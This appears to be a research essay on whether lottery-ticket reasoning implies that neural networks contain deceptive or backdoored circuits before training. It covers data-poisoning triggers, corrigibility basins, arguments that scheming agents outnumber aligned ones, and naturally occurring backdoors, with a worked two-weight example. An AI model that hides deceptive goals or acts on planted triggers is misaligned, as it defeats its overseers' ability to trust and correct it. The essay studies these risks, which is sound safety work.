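The safety researcher Abram Demski, in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), argued that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis imply that deceptive circuits exist before training begins. The argument has four steps:

1. Call the actual training T.
2. A clever enough person could design another training, T′, that produces nearly or exactly the same behaviour on T's examples but adds harmful behaviour on some other inputs.
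3. By lottery ticket reasoning, the ticket that lets T′ work is already in the network at initialisation, even if the network then goes through T.
4. This ticket performs well on T's examples, so nothing in T counts against it. T may well find it, and the network would then behave as if it had gone through T′.

The second step is the least doubtful. The writer Gwern pointed Demski to data-poisoning attacks, in which an attacker adds doctored examples to the training data. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image.

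But such a backdoor falls far short of deception. A classifier that labels every picture containing a yellow square as a bus has no purpose in classifying other pictures correctly. Demski deliberately uses a loose definition, which covers any system that seems aligned until it changes its behaviour at an opportune moment. He contrasts it with the definition used by Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, which requires a system to have its own objective, understand its training, and cooperate with that training to protect the objective. For deception in this stricter sense, T′ would have to produce an agent, and the network would have to be big enough to contain one.

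Demski first devised the argument as an objection to one form of the hypothesis because he found the conclusion silly, but he was no longer sure it was by the time he published the argument.

If the conclusion is right, it undermines safety proposals that rely on a "basin of corrigibility", a region of networks that accept correction. The network has to start inside the basin, and training has to keep it there. Demski says that most proposals concentrate on keeping it there and assume that it starts there, perhaps because a random network at least isn't actively deceptive. If a random network does contain deceptive tickets, a method that only avoids introducing deception would not address them.

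A commenter replied that a faint trace of deception may do no harm. Bad liars gain nothing by lying, and SGD would likewise strengthen a deceptive tendency only if the tendency already worked well enough to reduce the loss. Other small updates could reduce the loss without deception. Demski accepted that this depends on the training method, but argued that anyone making a basin argument has to address the starting network explicitly.

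### Rocks, statues and subnetworks

Whether a network contains a deceptive ticket before training depends on what counts as containing one. If subnetworks found by pruning count, the existence theorems show that a large enough random ReLU network of the kind they cover contains any sufficiently small deceptive agent. It also contains honest agents of the same size and an enormous number of networks that do nothing useful.

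One commenter objected that a rock contains deceptive agents in the same sense, because a rock viewed as a giant mixture of computations would surely include some that implement such agents. Another reader, commenting on *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, made a similar point using the example of a sculptor who says the statue was already in the stone, as if the carving had added nothing.

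The comparison with rocks slightly understates the concern about networks, because SGD changes a network's weights and could in principle strengthen a subnetwork, while no process searches rocks for agents. But the objection is right that the existence of a deceptive subnetwork under pruning is not by itself cause for alarm. By the earlier rough calculation, a deep subnetwork contributes almost nothing to the activity of the dense network around it, so SGD would have little signal with which to strengthen it.

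The ready-made circuit claim would be much more worrying, since it would mean that a deceptive agent was already running in the untrained network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that randomly drawn weights would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a very small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. Other networks could predict text equally well, and a circuit needs fewer weights than a whole model, so the relevant odds are better than that. Still, an agent that understood its own training would presumably need much more knowledge of the world than Pythia 31M has.

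### Whether T′ finds the deception or creates it

Another reply to Demski was that the ticket may become deceptive only because of T′. The commenter compared this to brainwashing. Perhaps someone could condition you to turn violent on hearing a codeword and to behave normally otherwise. The "ticket" for this behavior already exists, but it is just you, and you are not dangerous unless someone has brainwashed you.

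This reply fits the original hypothesis well, whose tickets are subnetworks that still need training. The same subnetwork can develop differently under T and T′. Demski agreed that the reply would remove the worry under the original hypothesis, but he thought it fitted the tangent-space version less well. In that version, each ticket is a complete function, fixed by a linear approximation at initialisation, so T′ selects a function that already includes the harmful behaviour.

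A model with two weights shows what this does and doesn't imply:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

Let x₂ be a trigger that is 0 in all of T's examples, where the target output is x₁. T′ adds examples with x₂ = 1, where the target output is x₁ − 10.

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Output without the trigger | Output with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At initialisation | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3x₁ | 0.3x₁ + 0.1 |
| After T | 1 | 0.1 | x₁ | x₁ + 0.1 |
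| After T′ | 1 | −10 | x₁ | x₁ − 10 |

The model is linear in its weights, so its tangent space contains every function it can compute, including the harmful one, which also fits T perfectly. But gradient descent on T never reaches the harmful function. The gradient for θ₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 throughout T, so θ₂ stays at 0.1.

The tangent-space version supports Demski's claim that the ticket exists, but not his claim that T would probably find it. In a real network, training on ordinary examples also changes the output on triggered examples, by an amount that depends on the kernel. That change could be harmful by accident, but nothing in T pushes it towards the particular behaviour that T′ trains.

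Wentworth also says that SGD picks more or less at random among the solutions that fit. If θ₂ were drawn at random from a standard normal distribution, it would be −10 or lower about once in 10²³ draws, so the harmful function would be available but extremely improbable.

### Counting the tickets

The remaining reply to Demski, which uses the same idea, is that deceptive tickets may exist and score as well as the others, but benign tickets may outnumber them. The benign majority would then determine the network's behaviour if the network works like a vote among its tickets, and if training instead picks one ticket at random, it would probably pick a benign one. Demski thought this might be a good answer if the mathematics worked out.

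The reply holds only if a network has many tickets. Grosse and Backes (2020) found in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* that networks do have several. Even with the same initial weights, each training run produced a different winning ticket unless they also fixed the other sources of randomness.

The closest experiments on relative numbers measure how much of weight space each kind of solution occupies. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some image classifiers on ordinary data and others on the same data plus wrongly labelled examples. The two groups correspond roughly to T and T′, and both fitted the ordinary data. The researchers then moved away from each solution in 500 random directions until the loss on the ordinary data passed a threshold, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region. The solutions trained with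 wrong labels took up much less volume. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about 3% of the original data was usually enough to make a noticeable difference.

Scherlis and Belrose found the same for an image network with 3.4 million weights, using a different measure of volume. They could detect the difference without access to the mislabelled data, and they hope such estimates will eventually help reveal backdoors or scheming. But they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, and they doubt that training samples solutions strictly in proportion to volume.

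These results favour the reply, but they concern classifiers that generalise badly, not agents that deceive. Fan and colleagues also found that solutions learned from a large, correctly labelled dataset took up less volume than solutions learned from a small part of it, when volume was measured using the loss on that small part, even though the former were much more accurate on new images. This makes the reply less comforting, because a small volume counts against good behaviour that the training data doesn't require as well as bad behaviour, so a network that stays honest in situations T never covers may also be a rare ticket.

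Safety researchers have used counting to argue the opposite. Many goals would give an agent a reason to behave well in training, but few of them match the intended goal, so deceptive agents might outnumber aligned ones. According to *Scheming AIs* (2023), a version of this argument makes up a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting such agents. But counting goals doesn't measure how much volume deceptive agents occupy in weight space, and nobody has measured that volume.

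*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives more direct evidence on whether T would find what T′ finds. It searched near the path that SGD takes, using a loss that rewarded errors on new data, and found badly generalising solutions close to every point on the path. As Demski's last step assumes, the loss on T's examples didn't rule out these solutions, but ordinary training with SGD still didn't end up at them.

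The best evidence for his last step comes from *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which reports that most kinds of deliberately planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. The two-weight model may explain why. T leaves θ₂ at its starting value, so about half of all random draws would make the trigger lower the output at least slightly. A large network has many such weights, and someone who searches for a trigger will often find one. The paper likens these backdoors to vulnerabilities in ordinary software. They arise by accident, and an attacker can exploit them even if the network has no plan.

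### Simplicity and models of the training process

The argument came up again in the comments on a later post, *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, where the discussion concerned an agent that understands how its training works and aims at high reward for its own sake. TurnTrout suggested that training might avoid producing such an agent. In TurnTrout's example, developers reward a pretrained model for approaching diamonds. If the first updates strengthen the model's concept of a diamond, it will soon earn its reward by using that concept, and too little gradient will remain to develop a circuit that models the training process.

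The post's author thought this was reasonable for smaller networks. But in a large enough network, random subnetworks would already contain both the wanted and the unwanted hypothesis, so the gradients would have to favour the wanted one specifically.

TurnTrout answered that they probably do. Each update goes in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and he expected simple features to account for most of the early progress, much as edge detectors do in image networks. A model of the training process is more complicated and would come later, if at all, when the earlier features would already be steering what the network learns. He also objected that the lottery ticket argument would imply that every loss function is unsafe, even a perfect one, because one can imagine a subnetwork whose only goal is a low loss, whatever the loss function is. Another commenter was willing to accept this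 implication and suggested it might be why alignment is so hard.

The post's author saw simplicity as the central issue. He thought a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would basically solve the problem of deceptive agents, but he doubted that the obvious measures exclude them. The shortest program that fits a lot of data about our universe may well model the universe, including the training process. Small circuits for complex tasks also tend to be real algorithms instead of lookup tables, so they may model the world deeply too.

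Others disagree even about the direction of the effect. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (evhub, 2022) argued that a bias towards simple models favours deceptive ones, while a bias towards fast computation favours aligned ones. *Scheming AIs* gives the simplicity argument for deception less weight than the counting argument, partly because the gain in simplicity looks small.

In the small transformers that Musat and colleagues studied, an early solution weakened the gradient for a later one, as TurnTrout expected, but did not eliminate it. In the larger language models that Xu studied, the attention heads that first performed a function often stopped performing it later. A harmless circuit that develops first may therefore delay a harmful one without preventing it.

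### Where the worry is empirical

Under the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, the presence of deceptive circuits is trivial because a large enough random network contains any circuit that fits, so it can't make deception more likely than honesty. Their presence is nearly trivial under the tangent-space version too, because a network with more weights than examples can usually fit whatever extra behaviour T′ requires. In both cases, it remains an open question which solution training on T reaches, although this could be calculated for a network that really stayed in its tangent space.

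Under the ready-made circuit claim, researchers could test the worry by searching an untrained network for a working agent. They are very unlikely to find one, since they have not found even a good cat detector or an induction head at initialisation. Under the original hypothesis, the empirical question is whether T itself pushes a trainable subnetwork to become deceptive, which depends mainly on the data and rewards.

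The question is hardest to answer under the selection conjecture, because a deceptive circuit might have a head start at initialisation without working yet. Nobody could recognise that head start without a description of the finished circuit, and no such description exists.

Developers who apply safety methods during fine-tuning start from a pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal about people and perhaps about how developers train AI systems. Demski's demand that anyone making a basin argument justify its starting point is stronger for such a model than for random weights. Even a proof that random networks contain no deceptive circuits would not rule out deceptive AI, because training could still produce those circuits.
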